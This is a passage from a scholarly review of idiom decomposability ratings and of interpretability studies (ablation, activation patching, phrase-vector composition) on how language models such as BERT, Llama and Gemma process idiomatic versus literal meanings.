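Even a stable average rating could mix several properties. The same 31 people gave "sticking your neck out" an average of 2.52 for decomposability but 3.68 for transparency, so they evidently treated the two as different. Researchers have distinguished them less consistently. Hubers and colleagues define transparency by whether a speaker can see the motivation for an idiom's meaning, but they asked people how clear the meaning was from the individual words, which sounds closer to compositionality. They also describe a study in which researchers asked the same question before and after showing people the correct meaning, and called the first answers transparency and the second decomposability.

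Familiarity is a more serious worry. Nordmann and Jambazova combined eight datasets and found that people rated more familiar idioms as more decomposable, with an average correlation of 0.29. The average correlation between decomposability ratings and how well people said they knew an idiom's meaning was 0.40. One explanation, which goes back to Keysar and Bly, is that people who know an idiom can no longer judge its words independently of its meaning. Someone who has used "spill the beans" for years to mean revealing secrets can easily feel that beans are somehow like secrets. Carrol, Littlemore and Dowens (2017) also found that familiarity clearly affected how transparent people thought an idiom was.

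The causation could run the other way, since idioms with guessable meanings are easier to learn. But one comparison suggests that experience affects the ratings. Nordmann and Jambazova translated 90 Bulgarian idioms word for word into English and had 36 English speakers rate them, with the meanings supplied. Almost all the idioms were new to these raters (average familiarity was 1.18 out of 7), yet they agreed with one another about decomposability more than the Bulgarian speakers did (an alpha of 0.30 against 0.12). Perhaps people who know an idiom each form their own sense of why it means what it does. The two groups also differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

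If decomposability is a real property of idioms, it should predict more than people's opinions about it, but there is little evidence that it does. Tabossi and colleagues found that it had no effect on syntactic flexibility, and that people recognised idioms faster than literal phrases whether or not the idioms were decomposable. Their *Why idioms are recognized fast?* (2009) reports a similar advantage for clichés, which suggests that the advantage comes from knowing the expression. In *The multidetermined nature of idiom processing* (2008), Libben and Titone ran several comprehension tasks on 219 idioms. Familiarity helped in all of them, but decomposability helped only when the task required an explicit judgement about meaning. We would expect this result if people work out decomposability when asked about it and make little use of it otherwise.

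### Whether noun compounds are easier to rate

Most tests of language models use noun compounds, and ratings of those seem more reliable. Garcia and colleagues found that people's judgements of compounds in particular sentences correlated strongly with their judgements of the compounds in general. The task is also more concrete, since whether climate change is truly a change in climate is less open to interpretation than whether the words of "bury the hatchet" contribute to its meaning. The compounds range from fully literal to fully idiomatic, which makes their order easier to reproduce than that of a list containing only idioms.

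Word2Vec's scores reached a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of 180 English compounds. Such a correlation cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability, so that reliability must be at least about 0.53. The best BERT setting did almost as well on the full set of 280 compounds, so noisy ratings were not the main reason for the much lower correlations in earlier BERT tests on the same set.

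*Annotating Compositionality Scores for Irish Noun Compounds is Hard Work* (Walsh, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) suggests that good ratings of compounds still take work. Three proficient speakers of Irish scored the compositionality of compounds from 0 to 5. *Mac tíre* ("son of land", wolf) gets 0, *mac léinn* ("son of learning", student) gets 1 and *mac dearthár* ("son of brother", nephew) gets 5. Walsh and colleagues measured agreement between each pair of annotators with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises near misses less than large disagreements. Over three rounds of training, kappa on the six-point scale ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 and did not steadily improve.

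Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. The annotators spoke different varieties of Irish with different levels of fluency, and judging the Irish term for "machine translation" requires knowing what machine translation is. Other cases had no obvious right answer. *Baile Átha Cliath* (Dublin) means "town of wattled fords", which no longer describes the place. Walsh and colleagues settled such cases by giving all names a default score of 0. This makes the scores more consistent, but a model that represented *Béal Feirste* (Belfast, "mouth of the tidal ford") as partly compositional would then score lower for departing from this convention.

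Averaging the ratings of three annotators also removes much less noise than averaging those of 30. If the kappas, which average about 0.47, are treated as agreement between single raters, the formula gives a reliability of around 0.7 for the mean of all three. That would still allow a correlation of about 0.85. The narrow range of scores may be a bigger obstacle. Only 39 of the 270 compounds annotated so far in a corpus of mixed modern texts scored between 0 and 2, so a ranking of the whole set would depend largely on fine distinctions among fairly literal compounds.

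### A measure of decomposability without raters

Mi and colleagues designed their measure of decomposability to avoid relying on human ratings. To measure a word's contribution to an idiom's figurative meaning, they hide the word and take the absolute change in the sentence's similarity to a version that replaces the idiom with its gloss. For example, in a pair of sentences about working out a person's maximum heart rate, one uses "rule of thumb" and the other uses its gloss, "general principle".

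They list four ways of combining the contributions into one score. Two are the mean and the maximum. The other two measure how evenly the contributions are spread over the words. If p is a word's share of the total, they are

Gini dispersion = 1 − Σp²

Entropy = −Σ p log p

The setting that agreed best with human ratings used a fifth method, adding up the contributions. The table gives combined scores for the two idioms for which Mi and colleagues publish each word's contribution. The sums are theirs, and the other scores follow from the formulas.

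| | "rule of thumb" | "food for thought" |
|---|---|---|
| First word hidden | 0.0774 | 0.0082 |
| Second word hidden | 0.0663 | 0.0105 |
| Third word hidden | 0.0666 | 0.0137 |
| Sum | 0.2103 | 0.0324 |
| Mean | 0.0701 | 0.0108 |
| Maximum | 0.0774 | 0.0137 |
| Gini dispersion | 0.665 | 0.652 |
| Entropy | 1.096 | 1.077 |

Mi and colleagues chose "food for thought" as more decomposable than "rule of thumb", but every method ranks it lower. Hiding "of" in "rule of thumb" also changes the similarity as much as hiding "thumb" does, although "of" can hardly carry a separate part of the meaning "general principle".

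The methods for combining the contributions also have problems. Gini dispersion can't exceed 0.667 for a three-word idiom or 0.8 for a five-word one, and both examples are close to the limit, so this score may mostly reflect the number of words. The sum tends to grow with the number of words too. In the best setting, "put someone's heart and soul" stood out as the most decomposable idiom, while the three-word "in the saddle" was among the lowest. Sentence length may also matter, because hiding one word changes a pooled vector less in a longer sentence. The sentence for "food for thought" has 30 words and the one for "rule of thumb" has 18.

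A more serious problem is that hiding a word can destroy the meaning of an opaque idiom. Without "bucket", "he kicked the bucket" no longer suggests death, so its similarity to "he died" could drop sharply. In "pop the question", "question" still hints at a proposal when "pop" is hidden, so the measure would give the opaque idiom the higher score. Using the absolute difference adds to the problem. If BERT's vector follows the component words, "bucket" may move the sentence closer to pails and further from dying, and hiding it would bring the sentence closer to the gloss. The measure would count that change as a contribution to the figurative meaning, even though the word had made the sentence less similar to the gloss. Mi and colleagues take absolute values so that positive and negative changes do not cancel out, but publishing the signed values as well would show how often this happens.

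### What the measure found

Mi and colleagues compared the model scores with human judgements of 90 idioms. The judgements came from *Going to town* (Bulkes and Tanner, 2017), which collected norms for 870 American idioms from 2,100 people. Raters answered yes or no to whether an idiom's parts contribute to its meaning. "Be a dark horse" has a rating of 0.09 and "go back to basics" 0.97. The correlations between the ratings and the model scores were weak but mostly positive. The highest was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.40), from the last layer of BERT-large.

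That figure is the best of many. The six models compared have 122 layers in total, and Mi and colleagues mention three similarity measures and five ways of combining the contributions, which would make 1,830 settings if they tried every combination. With 90 idioms, the correlation for a score unrelated to decomposability varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The best of just 50 independent scores of this kind would be expected to reach 0.24. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so 1,830 settings amount to far fewer independent attempts, but there could easily be 50. The confidence interval doesn't account for this selection, because Mi and colleagues calculated it after choosing the best setting.

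Noise in the human ratings is unlikely to explain the low correlation of 0.24. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to that level, the ratings' reliability would have to be about 0.12, which is very low. The model's scores are a likelier source of noise, since most idioms had only one or two sentences. Mi and colleagues suggest that people and models capture overlapping but distinct properties, which could also lower the correlation.

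Mi and colleagues also tested the idiom decomposability hypothesis. To measure an idiom's syntactic flexibility, they counted how often it occurs in a large web corpus in its basic form, with an added adjective or adverb, in the passive, and as a noun phrase such as "the breaking of her heart". They calculated the entropy of the five proportions, which is higher when an idiom's uses are spread more evenly. "Break somebody's heart" occurs in its basic form 75% of the time and in the passive 12% of the time, and has an entropy of 0.77, out of a maximum of 1.61.

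Human ratings of the 90 idioms had no significant relationship with flexibility. The model-based scores correlated weakly with flexibility, and often negatively, whereas the hypothesis predicts positive correlations. The strongest correlation was −0.16. In the setting closest to human ratings, the negative correlation was clearest for prepositional idioms such as "in a nutshell" (−0.24). These have no verb and can't become passive, so their low flexibility may have little to do with meaning. The hypothesis is mainly about verb phrases, and for those the correlation was −0.02.

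The result for human ratings agrees with Tabossi and colleagues, and together they weaken the hypothesis. However, Gibbs and Nayak asked people which variations were acceptable, whereas a corpus shows only which ones people use. The model-based result adds less evidence, because if the measure doesn't capture decomposability, its failure to predict flexibility is no evidence about decomposability.

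Frequency gave the clearest parallel between people and a model. People judged more frequent idioms to be less decomposable (a regression coefficient of −0.20), and BERT-large's scores followed the same pattern (−0.29), though only in the version that distinguishes capital letters. Mi and colleagues take this as a sign that frequent idioms are stored as whole units, and call the relationship robust. But none of the other models showed a significant effect. The human result is hard to reconcile with the finding that familiar idioms get higher decomposability ratings. In Nordmann and Jambazova's English data, corpus frequency had almost no correlation with decomposability (0.09). The relationship seems to depend on which idioms researchers use and on whether they count occurrences or ask people how often they encounter the idioms.

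### Idioms over the course of training

Mi and colleagues then studied how two larger models, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, learn idioms. Both have 7 billion parameters and process text from left to right, and their developers published checkpoints saved during training. At 100 checkpoints per model, Mi and colleagues measured the cosine between each idiom sentence and its gloss version, assuming that it rises as the model learns the idiom. They used regression to relate this cosine to training progress and to the idiom's frequency in the training data, surprisal, and decomposability. The decomposability scores came from BERT-large because the method requires a model that processes text in both directions.

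Sentences with more decomposable idioms were closer to their glosses, but this effect weakened during training. The interaction with training was −0.0010 for decomposability, −0.0008 for frequency and −0.0007 for surprisal, in standardised units. Mi and colleagues conclude that all three properties matter most early in training, and that decomposability matters more than the other two.

The coefficients support only part of this. An increase of one standard deviation in decomposability raised the cosine by 0.0099 on average. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, the effect would have fallen from about 0.012 at the start of training to about 0.008 at the end, so most of it would have remained. For surprisal, both the average effect (−0.0065) and the interaction were negative, so the effect grew stronger over time, contrary to the conclusion. The interaction for frequency was slightly larger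 than the one for surprisal, so the results do not support Mi and colleagues' suggestion that frequency matters much less.

All these effects are tiny. The cosines were above 0.9, as expected for two sentences that share most of their words, and they rose by only about 0.013 over training. Without a comparison in which literal phrases are replaced by their paraphrases, it's unclear whether even that small rise is specific to idioms. The very low p-values aren't much help, because the regression treats measurements of the same sentence at many checkpoints and layers as separate observations. The analysis is a useful way to study when idiomatic meanings develop, but it needs a better measure of decomposability before it can show whether degree matters.

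### Similarity between idioms and paraphrases

A simpler method produced closer agreement with human ratings. Pagliai and Flor, in *Correlating human ratings of idiom transparency and decomposability with computational semantic relatedness*, took 150 idioms that native speakers of English and Italian had rated on five-point scales. They turned each idiom and a literal paraphrase of its meaning into vectors and calculated the cosine between the two. The cosines correlated with the ratings of transparency and decomposability at 0.3 to 0.5 for both languages and for several embedding models, including multilingual ones.

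Consistent results across languages and models would be unlikely if the ratings were mostly noise, but they don't show that the models represent degrees of idiomaticity. A model that fully represented the idioms' figurative meanings would place "kick the bucket" as close to "die" as it places a decomposable idiom to its paraphrase, and the correlation would disappear. Pagliai and Flor treat the cosine as a comparison between an idiom's literal and figurative meanings. On that reading, the correlation exists because the vectors reflect the component words, as in He and colleagues' substitution tests. Paraphrases that repeat a word of the idiom could add to the effect.

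### Noise and results that run the wrong way

Random noise in the ratings pulls correlations towards zero, so it can explain why an expected correlation is weak, but not why a strong one appears where theory predicts none. It can't explain why similarity to true synonyms rose with compositionality in the substitution tests, and less noisy ratings would probably have made that correlation stronger. Some of the other evidence doesn't involve ratings. BERT placed "grey matter" closer to "silvery material" than to "brain", and CamemBERT showed no gradient across classes that came from lexicographers.

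Bias is harder to dismiss than noise because it can create a correlation or change its direction. In the English and French datasets that Cordeiro and colleagues used, more frequent compounds got higher compositionality ratings. If familiarity makes a compound seem more literal, a model whose vectors are sensitive to frequency could correlate with the ratings, positively or negatively, without representing compositionality. Researchers could check for this by recalculating the correlations with frequency and familiarity held constant. They could also ask the same people to rate how similar "grey matter" is to "brain" and to "silvery material", which would replace a general question about idiomaticity with the comparison used to test the model.

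## Whether models retrieve idiomatic meanings or compose them

A person who hears "kick the bucket" might retrieve the meaning "die" for the whole phrase from memory, or might first work out the literal meanings of "kick" and "bucket." Researchers can investigate the same question in a language model without human ratings by examining its internal states as it processes an idiom.

Knowing whether a model retrieves or composes idiomatic meanings would help show whether it represents degrees of idiomaticity, but wouldn't settle the question. A model that retrieved every idiom whole might store separate entries for "kick the bucket" and "pop the question" without recording which is more idiomatic. A model that combined retrieval with composition could have something closer to a scale if it relied more on the meanings of the individual words for some idioms than for others.

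### Vectors, attention and translation

The earliest evidence comes from observing models without interfering with them. Tian, James and Son (2023), in *How Are Idioms Processed Inside Transformer Language Models?*, examined BERT, multilingual BERT and DistilBERT. For each of 838 English idioms, they wrote a sentence containing it ("I'm feeling under the weather today"), a plain version ("I'm feeling unwell today") and two unrelated sentences that use one of its words literally. In every layer of all three models, the idiom sentence was closer to its plain version than to a random sentence. The vector for a word such as "bush" also differed more between "beat around the bush" and a literal sentence than between two literal sentences. Words inside idioms also received less attention from the other words in the sentence.

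The sentence comparison is weak evidence, because "I'm feeling" and "today" appear in both versions but not in a random sentence. The single-word result is more convincing, but it shows only that the models distinguish two uses of "bush", as contextual models do for ordinary ambiguous words.

The attention result may not generalise either. In *Attention on Multiword Expressions*, Zaitova, Hirak and colleagues (2025) measured attention to 227 idioms per language in six large BERT-type models, each trained on a different language. Attention to idioms peaked in layer 1 in English and Russian, layer 3 in German and Polish, layer 4 in Ukrainian and layer 12 in Dutch. Further training on tasks such as recognising names changed the pattern, and in Russian it mostly reduced attention to idioms. The study had no literal phrases for comparison, and its idioms included expressions like "from A to Z"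 and the Dutch for "now and then", so it can't show whether the models group the words of an idiom together.

Translation gives clearer evidence, because the output shows whether the model took an idiom figuratively. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, studied models that translate from English into seven European languages. They used about 37,000 sentences containing figurative and literal uses of 1,482 expressions. They labelled a translation word-for-word if it contained a literal equivalent of one of the idiom's key words, usually a noun, and a paraphrase otherwise. The models translated 76 to 82% of the figurative uses word for word. Some of those translations may be correct, since two languages can share an idiom, but the high rate suggests the models usually composed the meaning from the words.

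When a model paraphrased an idiom, the idiom's words attended more to one another and less to the surrounding sentence than the words of a literal phrase did. Dankers and colleagues then blocked attention to one noun at a time. Compared with literal phrases, the vectors of a figurative idiom's other words changed more when the blocked noun was inside the idiom and less when it was outside. The part of the model that writes the translation also drew less on the idiom's noun. These results fit a model that treats the idiom as a unit and retrieves a translation for it.

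They also tried to remove the information that leads the model to paraphrase idioms. They trained 50 classifiers, one after another, to predict which figurative idioms the model would paraphrase, and after each one they deleted from the vectors the information the classifier had used. On average, between 27% (Swedish) and 40% (Spanish) of an idiom's paraphrases then became literal. For example, the Italian translation of "hand in hand" changed from *di pari passo* ("at equal pace") to *mano nella mano* ("hand in hand").

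The control experiment weakens this evidence that the models use information about figurative meaning. When Dankers and colleagues instead deleted information about whether the idiom's words were common or rare, 27 to 34% of the paraphrases became literal. For German and Swedish, the two deletions made the same share of paraphrases literal. The models seem to translate literally after almost any disturbance, so only the additional effect in languages such as Spanish (40%, against 30% in the control) is evidence that they use figurative meaning in particular.

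### Recalling the last word

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, looked for the point at which a model retrieves an idiom. They tested whether the model could supply the last word, such as "ear" after "play it by". They collected 814 idioms of at least four words and left out those with an easily guessed ending, such as "it's raining cats and dogs". GPT-2 medium completed 45% of the idioms correctly and GPT-2 large 48%, compared with 28% for BERT-base and 37% for BERT-large.

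To follow the process, Haviv and colleagues converted the vector at each layer into probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, as if that layer were the last. When a model completed an idiom correctly, the right word first rose to the top rank while its probability stayed close to zero. Its probability then rose steeply in the later layers, to an average of more than 0.6. For short passages from Wikipedia, the two phases were much less distinct and the final probability was only about 0.2.

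They then switched off most of the feed-forward computation, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, in up to three neighbouring layers of GPT-2 medium. Doing this in early layers often changed the prediction, while doing it in later layers rarely did, which suggests that recall happens early. Switching it off in the first layer changed the prediction for all 100 idioms tested. However, every later layer depends on the first, so ordinary predictions might have suffered just as much. The experiment can't rule this out because it included only memorised idioms.

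Haviv and colleagues also found the two phases for memorised facts, so these aren't specific to idioms. Like the masked-word results for CamemBERT, the phases concern wording, and a model could supply "ear" without representing that the phrase means to improvise.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out which parts of a model contribute to an idiom's meaning, researchers change the model's activations, the numbers that its parts produce while processing a text. A survey of such methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), distinguishes ablation, or knockout, which sets an activation to zero or to an average value, from patching, which replaces it with the activation that the same part produced for a different input.

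Suppose a researcher runs a model on "He would kick the container because he was so" and the model continues with "angry". The researcher then inserts activations from "He would kick the bucket because he was so" at the matching places. If the model now continues with "old" or "sick", the inserted activations must carry something of the meaning "die". Ablation tests whether the model loses that meaning without those activations.

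Neither method reveals the whole mechanism. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that patching shows a causal contribution in one set-up but does not completely explain the model's algorithm.

### Figurative and literal readings in Llama

Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiment of this kind in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*. They took 245 English idioms that people had judged to have a plausible literal reading and put each into an unfinished sentence, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). For each idiom, they then picked the 20 next words that most favoured the figurative paraphrase over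 the literal one, and the 20 that most favoured the literal one.

A sentence's figurative score F is the total probability that the tested model gives to the 20 figurative words, and its literal score L is the total for the 20 literal words:

F(s) = Σ p(figurative word | s)

L(s) = Σ p(literal word | s)

The effect of an intervention is the change in each score. The table shows the main results for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with one billion parameters. The last four rows give the largest change in any layer.

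| Intervention | Change in F | Change in L |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate attention in layer 1 at the idiom's words | −0.30 | +0.16 |
| Patch selected parts from the idiom into the literal paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.29 |
| Patch random parts in the same way | −0.008 | −0.005 |
| Patch "because" from the figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Patch "because" from the literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
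| Patch the idiom's words from the figurative paraphrase, keeping "because" | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Patch the idiom's words from the literal paraphrase, keeping "because" | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Ablating attention at the idiom's words in the model's second layer (layer 1, counting from 0) made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. Ablating the feed-forward part of the earliest layers had a similar effect, while ablating anything from layer 4 onwards did very little. Oh and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. They found that early layers were also important in Llama 3.1 8B and in the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

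Early layers could matter for any phrase, so Oh and colleagues repeated the ablation on the paraphrases. Layer 0 mattered for all the sentences, but ablating layer 1 did much less damage to the paraphrases than to the idioms. This difference is the best reason to call the process retrieval, since "kick the container" also requires a model to combine words. The comparison isn't perfect, because "kick" alone may be enough to predict "angry".

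Oh and colleagues used a patching experiment to test whether these parts are sufficient. They selected the early feed-forward parts and the 20 attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) whose removal most consistently lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. They then copied the activations of these parts from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase. This shifted the model towards figurative continuations, whereas copying the activations of random parts had almost no effect.

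The control is weaker than it looks. Of the 20 selected heads, 18 are in layers 0 to 3, but 16 of the 20 random heads listed in the paper are in layer 4 or later, where ablating even a whole layer's attention changed little. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that early layers matter than that these particular heads are special. Random heads from the same early layers would make a better control.

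The effect also varied widely between idioms. The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The score is a sum of probabilities, so it can't change by more than 1. If it had never fallen, the standard deviation could have been at most 0.38, so the patch must have made the figurative reading less likely for some idioms. Some of this variation could reflect differences in idiomaticity, but Oh and colleagues did not test for this.

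Some of it is probably noise from the word lists. For "They let him off the hook because he was a", the literal paraphrase is about removing someone from fishing tackle. The literal list contains "fish", but also "thief" and "criminal", which would suit the figurative reading at least as well. For idioms like this one, a rise in the literal score doesn't show that the model has adopted the literal reading.

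### Two routes to the next word

Oh and colleagues found that the model keeps the literal meaning alongside the figurative one, which the early layers appear to retrieve. The two meanings reach the final prediction by partly separate routes. One route passes through the word after the idiom, "because". From about layer 4, that word's vector was more similar to the figurative paraphrase than to the literal one. Patching in its middle-layer activations from either paraphrase shifted the prediction towards that paraphrase.

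The other route runs directly from the idiom's own words to the prediction. Oh and colleagues isolated it by patching the idiom's words while restoring the original activations at "because". Inserting the figurative paraphrase lowered the literal score by up to 0.25, while inserting the literal paraphrase lowered the figurative score by 0.10. They infer that the direct route mainly carries the literal meaning.

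At least part of this asymmetry has a simpler explanation. "Kick the container" is much closer to "kick the bucket" than "die" is, so inserting the literal paraphrase changes the sentence less. Comparing the size of each effect with the size of the change in the activations would show how much of the asymmetry this leaves unexplained.

The two routes could help explain why phrase vectors seem to follow the component words. In the substitution tests, He and colleagues averaged the vectors of the phrase's tokens. If a model such as Llama passes much of the figurative meaning to the next word and keeps more of the literal meaning in the phrase, that average will look too literal even when the model has interpreted the idiom correctly. Repeating a substitution test with the vector of the following word would be an easy way to check this, but nobody appears to have done so.

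Oh and colleagues also added a sentence of context before the idiom. With a figurative context, ablating the early feed-forward layers reduced the figurative score by as much as 0.62. With a literal context, ablating layer 1 still reduced it by 0.33, so this model apparently begins to retrieve the figurative meaning even when the context supports the literal one. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then moves the interpretation towards the literal reading.

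### Eight idioms in Gemma 2

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, reached a similar conclusion about early layers with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and a different method. Gomes corrupted each idiom by replacing one word with a near-synonym, rather than contrasting figurative with literal readings. "That was a piece of cake" became "That was a slice of cake", and "kicked the bucket" became "booted the bucket". These changes keep the grammar and most of the literal meaning, but the phrase is no longer an idiom.

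Gomes measured the cosine between the last token's vector in each sentence and the last token's vector in a sentence that states the idiom's meaning, such as "That was easy". By layer 4, the cosine was about 0.6 for "a piece of cake" and below about 0.45 for the corrupted versions. Gomes then used path patching, which replaces the activations passing along one connection between parts of the model at a time, here with activations from the corrupted sentence. Gomes kept the connections whose replacement changed the cosine by more than a small threshold.

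Most of the important attention between the idiom's words was in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this processing happened at the idiom's last word. This makes sense because the model reads from left to right, and "a piece of" might continue with "paper". One attention head in layer 2 contributed to six of the eight idioms, and three heads in layer 1 also recurred. Gomes calls them "Idiom Heads".

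These heads don't seem to detect idioms in general. For four idioms, Gomes measured how strongly the head in layer 2 matched each noun with each verb. "Bucket" scored 72 with "kicked" but 10 with "missed", and "boat" scored 70 with "missed" but 18 with "kicked". The head therefore appears to recognise particular pairs of words. This fits retrieval well, but there is no sign, at least in this head, that the model places idioms on a common scale.

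The eight idioms differ in how much their words contribute to their meaning. In "missed the boat" and "faced the music", the verb keeps its meaning, and Gomes's paraphrases repeat it ("You missed the opportunity", "He faced the consequences"). Among the six idioms for which the model used the head in layer 2, these two had the smallest drops in cosine, at 0.09 each. The other four ranged from 0.11 for "pulling your leg" to 0.20 for "kicked the bucket". This is only weak evidence that the model relies more on retrieval for opaque idioms. A repeated verb keeps the two sentences similar whatever happens to the idiom, which could reduce the drop by itself. These two idioms would also have the smallest drops of the six by chance one time in fifteen.

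### Memorised and compositional idioms

Tests suggest that larger models use both retrieval and composition. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, asked four models to choose an idiom's meaning from five options in six languages. They counted an idiom as memorised if the model could supply its last word. In English, GPT-4o answered correctly for 96% of memorised idioms and 90% of the others, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 93% and 78%. Both models were more likely to know an idiom's meaning if they had memorised its wording, but they also got most of the unmemorised idioms right.

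Kim and colleagues then had each model rate, from 1 to 5, how far an idiom's meaning follows from its words. In every language, models gave higher ratings to the idioms they had understood. GPT-4o's ratings in English averaged 2.69 for idioms it had answered correctly and 2.09 for those it had answered wrongly, but Aya-Expanse-32B's averages in Turkish were almost equal (3.12 and 3.07). Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that models work out the meanings of more compositional idioms from their words.

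This is one of the few results on retrieval and composition that involves degrees of idiomaticity, but familiarity could also produce it. People who know an idiom well tend to find it more decomposable, and a model's ratings might have the same bias. The comparison would be more informative if it covered only idioms the model had not memorised, because retrieval could then explain less of the difference.

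### A graded version of the experiment

Oh and colleagues chose their idioms because they have plausible literal readings, and did not sample them along a scale of idiomaticity. They also treated interpretation as a choice between figurative and literal. Their results can therefore show that Llama handles idioms differently from paraphrases, but not whether it handles "kick the bucket" differently from a more transparent idiom in the same set, such as "bite off more than you can chew".

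An easy first step would be to collect decomposability ratings for the same 245 idioms and correlate them with the effect of ablation on each one. A sample of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18. The patching results vary widely, so there is much to explain, although noisy word lists would make any relationship harder to find.

A full version would need phrases spread evenly across the scale, from opaque idioms through decomposable ones to equally common literal phrases. The American norms that Mi and colleagues used could supply the idioms. The researcher would then replace the activations for one word at a time with those from a literal use of the same word. Replacing the activations for "question" in "pop the question" with those from "answer the question" should preserve some of the idiom's meaning, whereas replacing those for "bucket" in "kick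 the bucket" with those from "fill the bucket" should remove nearly all of it.

If a model only retrieves stored units, the damage should differ between idioms and literal phrases but not vary with the idioms' opacity ratings. If its processing reflects degrees of idiomaticity, the damage should increase with opacity among the idioms alone, after controlling for frequency, familiarity and length. Including literal phrases in that correlation would repeat the problem with Liu and Lareau's four-step scale.

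Even a clear gradient could arise because some words contribute more than others, without the model representing idiomaticity as a quantity. To test whether the model represents it that way, a researcher could look for a direction in the model's vectors that predicts the ratings of phrases it was not fitted to, and then move a phrase's vector along it. If the direction affects the model's predictions, moving "pop the question" towards the literal end should make literal continuations more likely.

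## Whether further training makes phrase vectors less dependent on component words

In substitution tests, most phrase vectors stayed close to the vectors of their component words. More training will do little to change this if it results from how transformers combine vectors, but better training could change it if it only reflects what models learn from ordinary text.

Zeng and Bhat (2022), in *Getting BART to Ride the Idiomatic Train*, expect phrase vectors to be compositional overall because attention turns a word's vector into a weighted sum of the vectors around it. They add that individual idioms are rare, which makes them harder to learn. Their argument omits the feed-forward part of each layer, which transforms every vector after attention has mixed it with others, so the result need not be a weighted sum of words. Oh and colleagues found that removing this computation from the earliest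 layers of Llama 3.2 1B made figurative continuations less likely. The models' design may favour composition, but it doesn't rule out a separate idiomatic meaning.

### Phrases with the same words in reverse order

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, tested whether phrase vectors encode more than the phrases' individual words. They took 3,345 pairs of English phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1, and calculated the cosine between the two phrases' vectors in every layer of BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, RoBERTa (BERT with an improved training procedure) and XLM-RoBERTa (RoBERTa's multilingual version).

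Phrases with similar meanings often share words, so a model's similarity scores could match people's ratings just because of that overlap. To control for this, Yu and Ettinger repeated the test on the 410 pairs that have the same words in reverse order. People rated "adult female" and "female adult" 0.81 for similarity, but "law school" and "school law" only 0.38.

Miletić and Schulte im Walde report that the correlation with human ratings falls from about 0.6 on all pairs to about 0.2 on reversed pairs. Yu and Ettinger describe many of the correlations on reversed pairs as roughly zero. Putting the phrases into sentences raised the correlations, but the highest was still below 0.3.

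Some drop was inevitable, because a model that only averaged static word vectors would give every reversed pair a cosine of exactly 1, and identical scores can't correlate with anything. Any agreement on these pairs must come from how the words combine, and ratings of phrases as odd as "school law" may be noisy. But a second test that didn't use cosines had a similar result. Yu and Ettinger trained classifiers to recognise paraphrases from the phrase vectors, and accuracy was very high when word overlap varied. When every pair shared exactly half its words, accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, and about 60% at best with sentence context.

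Most of these phrases are not idioms, so the results suggest that dependence on component words is a weakness in how these models represent phrases in general, though it is easier to see with idioms.

### Rebuilding a phrase from its parts

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, measured how well a phrase's vector can be predicted from the vectors of its two parts. They used 823,000 English phrases and four models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and DeBERTa, another relative of BERT. The formula that worked best in most cases was

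v(phrase) ≈ α₁ · v(left part) + α₂ · v(right part) + β

where training sets the two weights and the constant vector β. For BERT, the weights were 12 and 20, so "green eggs and ham" is 12 times "green eggs" plus 20 times "and ham" plus β.

Miletić and Schulte im Walde report that even simply adding the component words' vectors gave an average cosine of 0.92 with the phrase's actual vector for BERT, and above 0.99 for RoBERTa and DeBERTa. These figures are inflated because the models' vectors point in similar directions, so comparing idioms with ordinary phrases is more useful. If a model gives idioms meanings of their own, addition should approximate their vectors less closely.

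Liu and Neubig matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical pattern and similar frequency, such as "school of hard knocks" with "field of social studies". They kept the pairs in which people had rated the idiom as less compositional. The best result came from RoBERTa's marker at the start of the input, for which the formula fitted the idiom worse than the ordinary phrase in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the same marker in BERT, the figure was 46%.

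The fit was also barely related to how compositional a phrase was. Three people rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional), and the highest correlation between their average ratings and the fit was 0.19, again with RoBERTa. Five of the eight combinations of model and vector gave correlations between −0.05 and 0.02. Noise in the ratings can't explain such low correlations, because the raters' agreement (an alpha of 0.66) implies a reliability of about 0.86 for the average of three, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.92.

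Matching for frequency made this a stricter test than most, because people tend to rate frequent phrases as more compositional. But the choice of vectors probably lowered the models' scores. Liu and Neubig used only the last layer and gave the models each phrase without a surrounding sentence. In the systematic search of BERT settings, late layers did badly and comparisons with the sentence context did best. The correlation of 0.19 is therefore weak evidence about what the rest of the model represents.

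The models' vectors also failed to reflect which word contributes more to a phrase's meaning. When people judged that one word contributed more, the phrase's vector was closer to that word's vector in only 44 to 53% of cases. RoBERTa, for example, placed "noble gas" closer to "noble" than to "gas".

### Training on paraphrases and sentiment

In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021), Yu and Ettinger tried to repair the weakness they had found. They trained the same five models on two tasks that seemed to require composition, then repeated the tests. One task was to recognise paraphrases among pairs of sentences with nearly identical words. The other was to predict the sentiment of phrases of various lengths, using 215,154 phrases labelled on a five-point scale.

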